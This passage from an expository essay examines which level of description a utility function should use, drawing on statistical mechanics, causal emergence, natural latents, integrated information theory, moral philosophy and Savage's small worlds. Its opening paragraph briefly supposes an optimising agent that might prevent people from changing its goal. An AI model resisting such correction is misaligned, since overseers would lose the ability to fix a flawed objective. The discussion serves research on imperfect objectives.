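The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes with the greatest sensitivity, or extra utility per unit of resources. At the start, sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is good at that point. All four sensitivities are equal at the midpoint, where the designer should stop. This works if the agent wastes no resources, moves slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent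 them from changing its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among work on limiting how strongly a system optimises an imperfect objective, and stopping at the midpoint is one such limit.

However, the designer can recognise the midpoint only by knowing how much diversity and well-being remain. The agent's utility function can stay coarse for a while, but somebody has to keep track of the distinctions it omits.

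## Whether physics singles out a level of description

The same system can have many closed partitions. In the methods described so far, someone chooses among them by deciding what to predict, as Shalizi and Moore accept, or what to reward. If one coarse-graining were natural regardless of what anyone cared about, a utility function could take its macrostates from physics. Statistical mechanics is the obvious place to look for such a coarse-graining, because physicists routinely coarse-grain there and get the right answers.

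### Why some partitions of a gas work

Boltzmann's method of counting the molecules in each cell of position and momentum also predicts how the molecules of a gas in equilibrium divide up by energy. The cells are of equal size. If n₁ molecules are in one cell, n₂ in the next and so on, the number of ways to arrange the n molecules is

n! / (n₁! × n₂! × …)

For an even split in the four-particle box, this gives 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6, the size of the largest cell of the count partition. For a gas with a fixed total energy, the division with the most arrangements is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which agrees with experiments. In this distribution, the number of molecules in a cell falls exponentially as the cell's energy rises.

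Frigg points out that nothing in classical mechanics suggests using cells, but Boltzmann's argument works only with the right ones. The cells can't be too small, because each has to hold many molecules, and the entropy diverges as their size approaches zero. Boltzmann first divided the range of energies, which gave the wrong distribution.

Physicists usually justify the cells in one of two ways. Some argue that because instruments have finite resolution, the cells should reflect what people can hope to measure. Frigg replies that a gas approaches equilibrium regardless of what anyone knows about it. Other physicists appeal to an objective gap between microscopic and macroscopic scales. Classical mechanics contains no obvious gap, though in quantum mechanics Planck's constant limits how precisely a state can fix both position and momentum. Frigg's deeper objection is that both justifications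 concern only the size of the cells, so neither explains why cells of position and momentum work and cells of energy don't.

Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2019) note in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* that, under the laws of motion, a region of phase space keeps its volume as the system evolves, however much its shape changes. This is a reason to measure macrostates by their volume in position and momentum. For molecules moving in three dimensions, equal steps of energy cover unequal volumes, so counting the steps equally gives them the wrong weights. But the conservation of volume doesn't determine where to draw the boundaries between macrostates.

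### Robertson's defence of coarse-graining

Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, argues that a coarse-graining is justified if we can work out how the coarse description changes over time without using the discarded detail. The paper is about irreversibility. The fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time, but a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water and never re-forms. Under a microscope, the ink forms fine threads, while from a distance the water looks evenly blue.

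Physicists treat probabilities in a similar way. They describe a system by a probability density ρ over X and split it into a relevant part ρ_r, which the coarse description keeps, and an irrelevant part ρ_ir, which it leaves out. The exact equation for ρ_r refers both to ρ_ir at the starting time and to the past of ρ_r. Two assumptions remove these references. One is that ρ_ir is zero at the start, and the other is that the influence of the past dies away before ρ_r has changed much. The equation then becomes

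dρ_r/dt = D ρ_r

where D is a fixed rule. Robertson calls dynamics like this autonomous, and it is the counterpart of closed dynamics for probability densities. A coarse-graining can easily lack it. One can define the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge, but to find out where it will be tomorrow, one may have to follow every individual and then average again.

Some critics call the irreversibility an illusion, arguing that entropy rises only because physicists throw away information at every step of the calculation. Robertson answers that one can let the exact density evolve and coarse-grain just once, at the end. When both methods give the same result, the repeated coarse-graining isn't what makes the entropy rise.

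The methods don't always agree. In the spin-echo experiment, spins in a magnetic field fall out of step until a radio pulse brings them back. The recovery depends on correlations between the spins, which the coarse description leaves out. Robertson's only explanation of why such cases are exceptional is that "nature is kind".

The other objection is that coarse-graining is anthropocentric, since people choose the cells. Robertson replies that physicists don't choose them to match what they can see, and that better microscopes would be unlikely to change the equations. Cells that do match an instrument's precision may have no autonomous dynamics, and whether a given coarse-graining has such dynamics is a fact about the system. She concedes that people's interests and abilities affect which patterns they find and use, as they do in any science. A creature small enough to handle single molecules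 might not see the second law of thermodynamics as an obvious regularity. She also accepts that the successful coarse-grainings don't look especially unified, and that her criterion won't help physicists discover new ones.

This is a good answer to the complaint that macrostates are a product of poor eyesight, but it can leave several coarse-grainings standing. The count, particle-1 and parity partitions of the four-particle box are all closed when a random particle switches sides at each step. Robertson wants the coarse dynamics to be irreversible as well, which narrows the field a little. To test this, one can use the entropy that Šafránek and colleagues define for any partition:

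S = −k Σ p_i × log(p_i / V_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the system is in cell i, and V_i is the number of microstates in that cell. If the box starts as LLLL, the entropy develops as follows, in units of k:

| Partition | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0 | 1.39 | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| Particle 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| Parity | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

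Requiring irreversibility rules out the parity partition, because the number of particles on the left alternates between even and odd and the entropy never changes. Under the other two partitions, the entropy rises and levels off. So autonomy and irreversibility together still give no reason to prefer the macrostates of someone who bets on the count to those of someone who bets on particle 1.

### The second law at different grains

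Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, shows that whether the second law of thermodynamics requires a particular set of macrostates depends on the version of the law. He treats thermodynamics as a theory of what an agent can do to a system. A coarse-graining then represents the limits of the agent's control, because it leaves out details that make no difference to what the agent can do.

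Wallace argues that one version of the second law of thermodynamics, that entropy never decreases, holds only relative to a coarse-graining. Suppose two boxes contain different isotopes of chlorine at the same temperature and pressure. Someone whose equipment can distinguish the isotopes can use the difference to cool the gases. To someone whose equipment can't, the cooling appears to violate the law, because entropy as they define it has decreased.

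Kelvin and Clausius stated the second law differently. In Wallace's informal wording of Kelvin's version, no process that can be repeated indefinitely extracts energy from a single heat bath, which is a very large body in equilibrium at one temperature. Clausius's version rules out repeatedly moving heat from a colder bath to a hotter one with no net input of energy. Both statements hold at every level of description, even for an agent who controls every particle, because the laws of motion never shrink the volume of a region of X. Such an agent can lower entropy as someone else defines it, but still cannot run an electricity grid indefinitely on heat from the air alone.

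Neither version of the second law singles out a privileged partition. The limits that Kelvin and Clausius described apply under every partition, so they can't pick one out. The entropy version does need a partition, but that partition depends on what some agent can control. Anyone who valued the amount of usable energy in the world would have to specify who would use it, because a person with better equipment can get more from the two boxes of chlorine.

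### Causal emergence

A more general proposal is to look for the level at which causes and effects determine each other most sharply. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, illustrates this with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading. The exact arrangement of the room's particles would be enough to predict the reading but wasn't necessary, since many other arrangements would have given the same one.

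Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced the theory in 2013, using a measure called effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its n states with equal probability and lets it run for one step. Effective information is the number of bits that the result then carries about the state the experimenter set:

EI = H(E) − H(E | C)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, when the cause is unknown, and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once the cause is known. Dividing EI by its maximum, log₂ n, gives what Hoel calls effectiveness, which is 1 when every state has its own definite effect.

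One of Hoel's examples has eight states. Four of them each lead with certainty to a different next state. The other four are interchangeable, because each moves at random to any of those same four. All eight effects are equally likely, so H(E) is 3 bits. Knowing the cause leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about the effect for the first four states and 2 bits for the interchangeable ones, an average of 1 bit. EI is therefore 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

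Merging the interchangeable states leaves five states, each with its own definite effect. H(E | C) falls to 0, and EI rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. By this measure, the coarse description captures causes better than the fine one.

Critics object to the assumption that the experimenter sets every state equally often. This puts the system in the interchangeable group half the time in the fine description, but only one time in five in the coarse description. If the experimenter kept the frequencies from the fine description, the coarse states would have probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2, and EI would stay at 2 bits. The whole gain of 0.32 bits therefore comes from changing the interventions. In a closed partition, a coarse description can never gain information while the frequencies stay the same, because each macrostate is a function of the microstate.

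Hoel still recommends equal frequencies at each level, because otherwise measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require weighting the calculation by the atoms in each. But his 2025 revision no longer needs this assumption to detect a gain, since it compares scores such as effectiveness without multiplying by log₂ n. In the eight-state example, effectiveness rises from 0.67 to 1 with equal frequencies, and from 0.67 to 0.86 with the original ones. The second gain comes from dividing by a smaller number. Both descriptions contain 2 bits of information, but the divisor falls from log₂ 8 to log₂ 5 in the coarse one.

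The revision also gives up the search for a single best level. It follows a path of ever coarser partitions and records how much each step adds to the score. The four-particle box shows how much depends on the measure:

| Partition | Number of cells | Effective information (bits) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 16 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Count | 5 | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| Parity | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
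| Particle 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Of these four partitions, the finest has the most effective information. The parity partition has the highest effectiveness, which is also the maximum possible, because the parity changes at every step. On a path from the microstates through the count partition to the parity partition, the microstates contribute 0.50, the count adds 0.13 and parity adds 0.37. Few people would care whether the number of particles on the left is even.

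Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still defines effective information with equally likely interventions. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes a rival definition that doesn't depend on any method of coarse-graining, so it avoids the choice of partition. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, report another criticism, that maximizing effective information doesn't account for how far the resulting macrostates are from being closed. It can therefore select a description that predicts badly. Later versions of the theory also require the macrostates to predict the microstates with a certain accuracy.

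### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell start from agreement between agents rather than from cause and effect. Their theorem about translating concepts places two conditions on Λ, the hidden variable that explains two observations, X₁ and X₂.

- Mediation: given Λ, the observations are independent, as the rolls of a loaded die are for someone who knows its bias.
- Redundancy: each observation alone determines Λ, as any small patch in a picture of a bicycle reveals the bicycle's colour.

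A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Suppose that Alice's model contains one, and that Bob makes the same predictions with a different hidden variable that satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be determined from either observation alone. Since the observations share information only through Bob's variable, Bob's variable must determine Alice's.

The converse holds because Bob could have used X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since both trivially satisfy mediation. Alice can therefore be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem also holds approximately, so if Alice's variable nearly satisfies the conditions, knowing Bob's leaves little uncertainty about it.

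It follows that any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other, so they encode the same distinctions. This comes close to identifying a natural level of description, since it doesn't refer to anyone's interests. However, Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and a different division can give a different answer.

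If all 16 microstates of the box are equally likely, the positions of particles 1 and 2 (X₁) are independent of the positions of particles 3 and 4 (X₂), so the only natural latent is a constant, which corresponds to the coarsest partition. Now let X₁ be the arrangement of the whole box at one moment and X₂ its arrangement 20 steps later. The number of particles on the left has the same parity at both times, so the parity can be read from either arrangement. Given the parity, the two arrangements are almost independent, so parity is a natural latent to a very good approximation.

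Neither division gives the count, which is what someone who earns a pound for each particle on the left cares about.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge. Babies can learn a new word from very few examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This makes it more plausible that some concepts are widely shared, but similar brains or similar training data could produce the same convergence, so it doesn't show that the shared concepts are natural latents. Most of the interesting natural latents are only approximate, because an exact one requires some function of X₁ to always equal some function of X₂.

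### The best partition for a given attribute

Liu and Zhang put proposals like Hoel's into a common form. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, and treat a coarse-graining Q as a map from a fine description to a coarse one. To compare the descriptions, one needs an attribute P, such as effective information. One also needs constraints on which maps are admissible. They might fix the number of macrostates, for example, or require certain structures to survive. An optimal coarse-graining is then

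Q* = an admissible Q that makes P(coarse description) as large as possible

Both P and the constraints are inputs to this formula. Liu and Zhang conclude that which view of a system is best depends on P and the constraints.

One of their examples is an irregular polygon with 81 corners. Averaging each group of nine neighbouring corners gives a polygon with nine. They measure how far each polygon is from perfect rotational symmetry and from perfect dihedral symmetry, which also includes reflections. For a fairly even polygon, the rotational distance falls from 1.652 to 0.826 and the dihedral distance from 0.546 to 0.076. For a less even one, the dihedral distance falls from 0.531 to 0.042, but the rotational distance rises from 7.163 to 7.843. Whether averaging makes the second polygon more symmetrical therefore depends on which symmetry is measured.

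Once someone has fixed the attribute, the answer is still not a matter of opinion. Liu and Zhang also reduce two networks of 450 nodes to nine nodes each, one for each community. A standard measure of efficiency rises from 0.29 to 0.88 in the network of loosely connected communities and falls from 0.57 to 0.52 in the network whose communities form a ring. The structure of the network determines these results, but it doesn't determine whether efficiency is the attribute to measure.

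Physics can supply many of the constraints on a partition for a utility function. Requiring closed dynamics, for instance, excludes most of the roughly ten billion partitions of the four-particle box. Liu and Zhang advise researchers to justify the attribute they want a coarse-graining to have before they pick one that scores well on it, since otherwise they may only confirm that a description they like scores well on a measure they like. An evaluator could equally take the attribute from ethics, and a physically natural level may not be the one that matters morally.

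Even with a fixed attribute and fixed constraints, several coarse-grainings can tie for the best score. When there are several attributes, each candidate may do better on some and worse on others. In the box, some ties are unavoidable because all four particles behave alike. Any attribute that depends only on the dynamics gives the particle-1 partition the same score as the corresponding partitions for particles 2, 3 and 4. Someone who has bet on particle 1 has a reason to prefer the particle-1 partition, but that reason comes from the bet rather than the dynamics.

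## Whether consciousness or ethics singles out a level of description

A partition can be excellent for prediction and still draw distinctions that don't matter morally. Taking the macrostates of a utility function from physics therefore requires a premise that connects prediction with value. The simplest such premise would be that if a partition is the best one for predicting a system, things get better or worse exactly when the system moves from one cell to another.

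Both halves of this premise look false. The temperature of a boulder on a lifeless planet predicts how it will exchange heat with its surroundings, almost regardless of how its molecules are arranged, but nothing seems better or worse if the boulder is at 300 kelvin instead of 290. A predictive partition can also miss something that matters ethically. If a patient feels agony during an operation and a drug then removes every trace of it, the future is the same as if the patient had felt nothing. A partition designed only to predict the future can therefore put the two cases in one cell, even though only one contains agony.

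A weaker premise is that every difference in value appears at some level that predicts well. It is more plausible, since pain, knowledge and institutions usually have effects, but it doesn't determine which level to use. The alternative is to start from what matters. If only experiences have final value, for example, one could look for the level at which experiences occur.

### The grain of a conscious system

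Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that every conscious system has its own grain. The theory starts from features it attributes to every experience, such as unity, and looks for physical systems with corresponding features. System integrated information, written φₛ, is high when a system's present state constrains its immediate past and future in a way that its separate parts can't account for. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its φₛ is higher than that of every overlapping system.

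The result depends on what one takes the system's units to be. In a brain, they could be synapses, neurons or groups of neurons, and their states could last a millisecond or a second. The theory selects the grain with the highest φₛ. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, give a procedure for finding it:

1. Start with the finest units that anyone could observe and manipulate. Each is either on or off, and the present state of all of them fixes the probabilities of the next.
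2. Calculate φₛ for every set of these units.
3. Allow a set to count as a single larger unit only if it scores higher than any system one could build from its members.
4. Try every way of deciding when the larger unit is on. For two small units there are 14 ways, leaving aside those in which the larger unit never changes.
5. Calculate φₛ for systems that contain larger units, and repeat with units that are larger still.

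The units of the winning system are its intrinsic units. The procedure doesn't apply directly to the four-particle box, because it requires each unit to change independently of the others given the present state, and in the box exactly one particle switches at each step. The smallest example in which a coarser grain wins has two units, A and B, both currently off.

| Present state | Chance that A is on next | Chance that B is on next |
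|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only A on | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Only B on | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both on | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each unit alone scores 0 and the pair scores 0.005, so the pair can count as a larger unit. The best rule is that the larger unit is on only when A and B are both on. If it is off, it stays off with a probability of 0.997, and if it is on, it turns off with a probability of 0.098. The average of these, 0.547, is the chance that it will be off when one knows nothing about its present state. Its score is then

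φₛ = 0.911 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547) = 0.788

where 0.911 is the probability that the unit was off one step earlier, given that it is off now. The larger unit therefore scores more than a hundred times as much as the pair it consists of.

The third step of the procedure stops people from inventing units. In another example, two small unconnected units score 0 as a pair. A very weak connection raises the pair's score to 0.005, but each unit scores 0.024 alone, so the pair still doesn't qualify.

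For someone who values only experiences, intrinsic units would determine most of the partition of microstates into cells. Marshall and colleagues infer from the theory that experience changes only when an intrinsic unit switches its state. Suppose the brain's intrinsic units are minicolumns (small columns of neurons) whose states last about 30 milliseconds. Changing the timing of a few nerve impulses without switching any minicolumn's state would then leave the experience unchanged, so the microstates with and without the change could share a cell.

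Neuroscientists need ion channels, synapses and single neurons to explain how the brain works, but according to the theory, only the intrinsic units at this grain account for what an experience is like. The theory's defenders therefore have their own reason to reject the premise that the best level for prediction is the one that matters.

### Objections to the procedure

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, are sympathetic to the theory's aims but argue that its measure is not well-defined for real physical systems. The procedure compares all possible grains, and for each one requires the probabilities of the next state given only the present state. At many grains, those probabilities also depend on earlier states, as they do for someone who sees only whether at least three particles are on the left of the four-particle box.

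Marshall and colleagues avoid the gap by treating all the microstates behind a macrostate as equally likely. In the box, this gives a chance of (4 × 1/4 + 1 × 1)/5 = 0.4 that at least three particles will still be on the left after the next step. But the actual chance is 1/4 if there are three on the left and 1 if there are four. The rule always produces a number, but that number depends on both the system and a convention for setting it up.

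The rule also requires a complete model of the finest units, which nobody has for a brain. According to Barrett and colleagues, researchers have never computed the theory's measures for a realistic model of any physical system. They add that the best theories in physics describe continuous fields rather than tiny units that are on or off, so the procedure may have no finest level to start from. Marshall and colleagues accept that in practice their principles can only guide the search for likely candidates.

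Even in a toy system, which grain scores highest depends on the version of the measure. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a system must have real alternatives to make a difference to itself. They therefore cap φₛ at a quantity that falls to zero as the system's next state becomes certain. The larger unit in the example above is almost certain to stay off, so its score drops from 0.788 to −log₂(0.997), or about 0.004. This is less than the pair's 0.005, so the finer grain scores higher. When Mayner and colleagues replaced the 0.05 in the example with other values, the larger unit scored higher only for values above 0.096.

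This revision changes the partition. Turning A on while B stays off could change experience if A and B are the right units, but not if the larger unit is the right one. The two papers appeared in the same month and share two authors, so the theory's developers haven't yet settled on a measure that someone could use to assign utilities.

Other objections would remain even if the measure were settled. Under the theory, a system is conscious only if no overlapping system has a higher score, so connecting a brain to something larger could in principle end its separate consciousness without changing anything inside it. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that this contradicts the theory's claim that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues answer that "intrinsic" need only mean independent of any outside observer's point of view. A macro-utility can accommodate the result either way,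 because its macrostates describe whole worlds, including what each brain is connected to.

A more serious problem for a utility function is that the theory measures how much consciousness there is, not how good it is. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates can have any amount of integrated information. Anyone who simply added up integrated information would have to prefer a sufficiently large idle grid to all human life. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would experience an empty, unchanging space, which is a minimal kind of consciousness however much integrated information the grid has. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it implies that the amount of integrated information isn't what people care about. They also find it hard to see how the theory could capture the capacity for suffering. So even if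 the theory identified the right grain, V would still have to distinguish agony from pleasure at that grain.

### Levels of a possibly conscious machine

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems could be conscious. They treat the grain of consciousness as the main point of disagreement between theories, and describe any system, brain or computer, at five levels. Each level is a coarse-graining of the one below it in the table.

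| Level | What the description keeps | A view that places consciousness there |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourism |
| Computation | The algorithm that turns inputs into outputs | Computational functionalism |
| Causal structure | How the physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information theory |
| Organism | Functions such as self-maintenance and regulating the body | Organismic functionalism |
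| Organism and environment | How the organism interacts with its surroundings | Enactivism |

The critical level for consciousness is the coarsest one that keeps every distinction relevant to experience. Two systems that are alike at that level have the same experiences, even if they differ at finer levels. At any coarser level, a conscious system and an unconscious one might have the same description. This criterion is like the value test for partitions, with "have the same experiences" in place of "are equally good".

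Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on which level of description matters for consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain on a computer wouldn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a hurricane doesn't make anything wet. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a simulated calculator really does add. A simulation keeps the computation, which is all that addition depends on, but discards the physical details that wetness depends on. Searle's comparison therefore assumes that consciousness also depends on such details.

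A network of four units and a computer with 117 parts illustrate the disagreement. They give exactly the same outputs, but the network's integrated information is 391.25 and the computer's is less than six. An analytic behaviourist has to put the two systems in the same cell, while a supporter of integrated information theory has to separate them.

Marshall and colleagues use one theory to calculate a grain for each system, whereas Chandaria and colleagues divide their confidence among theories that favour different levels. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that coarse-graining alone doesn't favour any particular set of levels, and that one could define a hundred. They include a level only if a serious theory places consciousness there and the features that the theory needs can't be described at the next coarser level. Their five levels therefore depend on existing theories, and a new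 theory could add a sixth.

They also call the assumption of a single critical level an idealisation. Milinkovic and Aru, for example, argue that brain processes, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, are so tightly connected that changing activity at one scale changes the entire computation. If consciousness requires this kind of organisation, a description at any one coarse scale may leave out something relevant.

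In illustrative calculations by Chandaria and colleagues, the probability that current large language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and how much confidence one places in each level. They stress that the range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and isn't an estimate from data. Someone who values only experiences faces similar uncertainty when choosing a partition, because they could know every physical fact about two computers and still not know whether to put them in the same cell.

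### Natural moral properties

Some philosophers have tried to find the right level through the meaning of moral words. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things, and he used this to explain how words get their meanings. On his view, "green" refers to ordinary greenness rather than to the property of being green until 2100 and blue afterwards. Both properties fit everything that people have ever called "green", but ordinary greenness is more natural. Philosophers call a property a reference magnet if words tend to refer to it because it is natural.

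The idea matters in ethics because of a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. On Earth, people's use of moral words follows the consequences of actions, while on an otherwise similar planet, Moral Twin Earth, it follows a set of duties. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen, 2018) describes a causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever its use is causally linked to in the right way. "Wrong" would then refer to different properties on the two planets, and their inhabitants would be talking past each other, even though they seem to disagree about the same thing.

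Dunaway and McPherson (2016) hold in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* that the most attractive answer is that moral words have a reference magnet. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, both communities can refer to it even though each makes mistakes about it. The same reasoning would yield a partition for a utility function. If "good" refers to such a property, worlds belong in the same cell when they have it to the same degree, regardless of anyone's interests.

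The weak premise is that, among the properties that roughly fit our use of moral terms, one is much more natural than the others. Lewis tied naturalness to physics, so that a property is more natural if it has a shorter definition in terms of fundamental physical properties. Happiness does badly by this standard because its definition would be enormously long, and many slightly different properties would have definitions of about the same length. Mark van Roojen's 2006 version of the theory makes naturalness relative to a field of study, so ethics can have natural properties of its own. This is more plausible, but the choice of partition then depends on ethics rather than physics.

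The impression that people on the two planets are talking about the same subject is also weaker evidence for a magnet if something else explains it. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) offers another explanation, based on what makes an interpretation of people's thoughts and words correct. This explanation relies on assumptions about right and wrong, so it can't supply a partition to someone who has no moral views yet.

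*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a problem that remains even if a unique reference magnet exists. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is wrong and what is wrong in the other planet's sense still has to decide which of the two to consult when choosing what to do. Learning that one property is more natural doesn't obviously help, just as the naturalness of temperature is no reason to care how hot a boulder is. The argument from reference therefore needs a further premise connecting naturalness with value.

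### Values without a natural pattern

John McDowell raised a different doubt about deriving the partition from non-moral facts. On his view, the things a moral concept applies to may have nothing in common that can be described without moral concepts. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. For example, cruel acts include torturing a cat, mocking someone's stammer and pointedly saying nothing to a grieving friend. Someone who didn't understand cruelty could study a long list of such acts and still be unable to tell whether a new act belonged on it.

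The thesis is compatible with supervenience. If two worlds with the same microstate can't differ in how much cruelty they contain, the microstates that contain cruelty form a set, and some partition separates them from the rest. That partition is hard to find. In the four-particle box, one can list the microstates that someone values, even if they fit no simple description, but nobody could list all the microstates of the world that contain cruelty. If McDowell is right, one can pick them out only by using the concept of cruelty.

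Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that this can't be right. A word applies to things because of how they are. People learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and largely agree. If the examples had no natural feature in common, learners would have nothing to carry over to new cases. So competent use of the word requires a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

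McDowell's supporters can reply that the common feature learners pick up is cruelty itself. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends the thesis against this argument and concludes that there is no compelling case against it. But the argument from learning has some force, because brains are physical and there must be some physical account of how they sort new cases. The pattern might just be "acts that people with this upbringing would call cruel", which is a pattern in people's responses and may not correspond to any simpler similarity among the acts. It could also differ from real cruelty wherever people make mistakes. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore give good reason to think that some pattern guides the use of moral words, but weaker reason to think that someone without any moral understanding could find the right partition.

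Shapelessness may not be special to ethics either. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that factors not specific to evaluation can explain both the shapelessness thesis and the observations that motivate it. "Chair" may be shapeless too. Chairs can be wood, steel or foam, with four legs or none, and a description of their particles might never reveal what they have in common. People can still count the chairs in a room.

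## How the ranking of options depends on the grain

If neither physics nor ethics settles which partition to use, two people can describe the same choice at different grains. Jeffrey's formula would still lead them to the same option, because it calculates every coarse value as an average, separately for each option. They may choose differently under other decision rules, or under expected utility if one of them gives a mixed outcome a single fixed value.

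### Jones and the convertible

Savage discussed the problem in a section of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which 園 (2000) quotes with a Japanese commentary in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)*. Savage's theory starts from an extreme idealisation in which a person makes only one decision in a lifetime, how to live, and considers every relevant uncertainty. The states that matter to this decision make up the grand world. Real people split the grand decision into isolated ones and describe each with a few distinctions, which gives a small world. The states of a small world form a partition of the grand world.

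In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure outcomes, but each is a gamble when described more finely. The convertible is more fragile, and only a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic would make up for that. Jones would regret buying either car if he or a relative fell ill and the family needed cash, but would be glad he had bought one if prices rose sharply. Savage concluded that what we call an outcome in a small world is really an act in the grand world, and that people may never come close to describing a true final outcome.

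The theory's formula is certain to be right only in the grand world, which nobody can write down. Yet according to Binmore (2017), Savage himself called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world.

### Bets that give the wrong probabilities

Savage wanted to know when a small world is good enough. He required it to yield the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. In his theory, someone who would rather win a prize if B happens than if C happens thinks B more likely. This inference works only if the prize is equally valuable either way. When the alternative to the prize is worth 0, the probability that one infers for B is

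Q(B) = P(B) × E(h | B) / E(h)

where P(B) is the person's real probability, E(h) is the prize's expected value, and E(h | B) is its expected value if B happens. Savage was a little surprised to find that if a small world satisfies all his axioms, its utilities agree with the grand world automatically. Its probabilities may not.

He illustrated this with a unit square. The grand-world state is a point (x, y) in the square, and all points are equally likely. The small world records only x, and the value of the prize varies across the square. If the value is x + y, for example, the inferred probability that the point lies in the left half is 3/8, although the real probability is 1/2.

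The same thing can happen to Jones. Suppose he thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely, and the convertible is worth 3 to him if the summer is sunny and 1 if it is rainy. A ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is sunny is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. A ticket with a 3/4 chance of winning it whatever the weather is worth 3/4 × 2, which is also 1.5. Jones is indifferent between the tickets, so anyone who treats "a convertible" as a single outcome will infer that he thinks the chance of a sunny summer is 3/4.

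Jones's choices are fine here, and only the inference about his beliefs is wrong. He would choose badly only if he used the convertible's average value of 2 for every ticket, because the sunshine ticket wins the convertible only when the convertible is worth 3.

Savage thought there was only a "remote" possibility of being misled like this. The numbers drawn in a lottery don't normally affect how much anyone enjoys a car, so bets on them reveal beliefs accurately. But he found no general way to check this condition without taking the grand world seriously, which he admitted was a reason for caution. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) notes that Savage later connected the section with a known difficulty in his theory, which assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann worked out that difficulty fully.

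### Values made up at one level

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, makes a deeper criticism. He argues that people construct their probabilities and utilities, and the small world itself, when they think about a problem, rather than having them ready-made. On his view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy that compares the decision with a gambler's in a game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing.

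*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that someone who puts a value on a new car is implicitly estimating the chances of losing their driving licence or becoming too ill to drive. If utilities existed in advance, the car's value could be an average over such possibilities. But if people construct utilities as they go, the value they give the coarse outcome "a new car" may not match the average they would get by valuing each possibility separately.

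The objection also applies to Jeffrey's theory. Partition invariance holds only for someone whose coarse values are already averages of their values for the detailed possibilities, although *Evidential Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) credits the theory with a neat solution to the problem of small worlds. Suppose Jones values the car at 2 as a whole, but his values for the detailed possibilities average 1.5. This violates the averaging formula, but the formula doesn't determine which of his values should change.

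Shafer's alternative is to start from goals. A goal is a set of ways things could turn out that the person decides to value whatever else happens. Each goal has a weight, and an act's score is the total weight of the goals it is sure to achieve minus the total weight of those it rules out. If the person also has ordinary probabilities, this amounts to maximising expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the total weight of the goals it achieves. This is a macro-utility on the partition whose cells are the possible combinations of goals met. If Jones gives a weight of 2 to owning a car and 1 to having savings, the four cells (neither, savings only, car only and both) are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. Further detail can't change these values, because Jones has decided that nothing else counts. But he has to stand by that decision even for outcomes in which he is too ill to drive.

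Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look instead for conditions under which it is safe to leave detail out. They consider a person who is aware of only some of the relevant facts and options. Two conditions together guarantee that the best choice in this small world will still be part of the best plan once the person becomes aware of the rest. One is that the facts the person considers are probabilistically independent of the others. The other is that total utility has the form

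u = u_r + u_u + k × u_r × u_u

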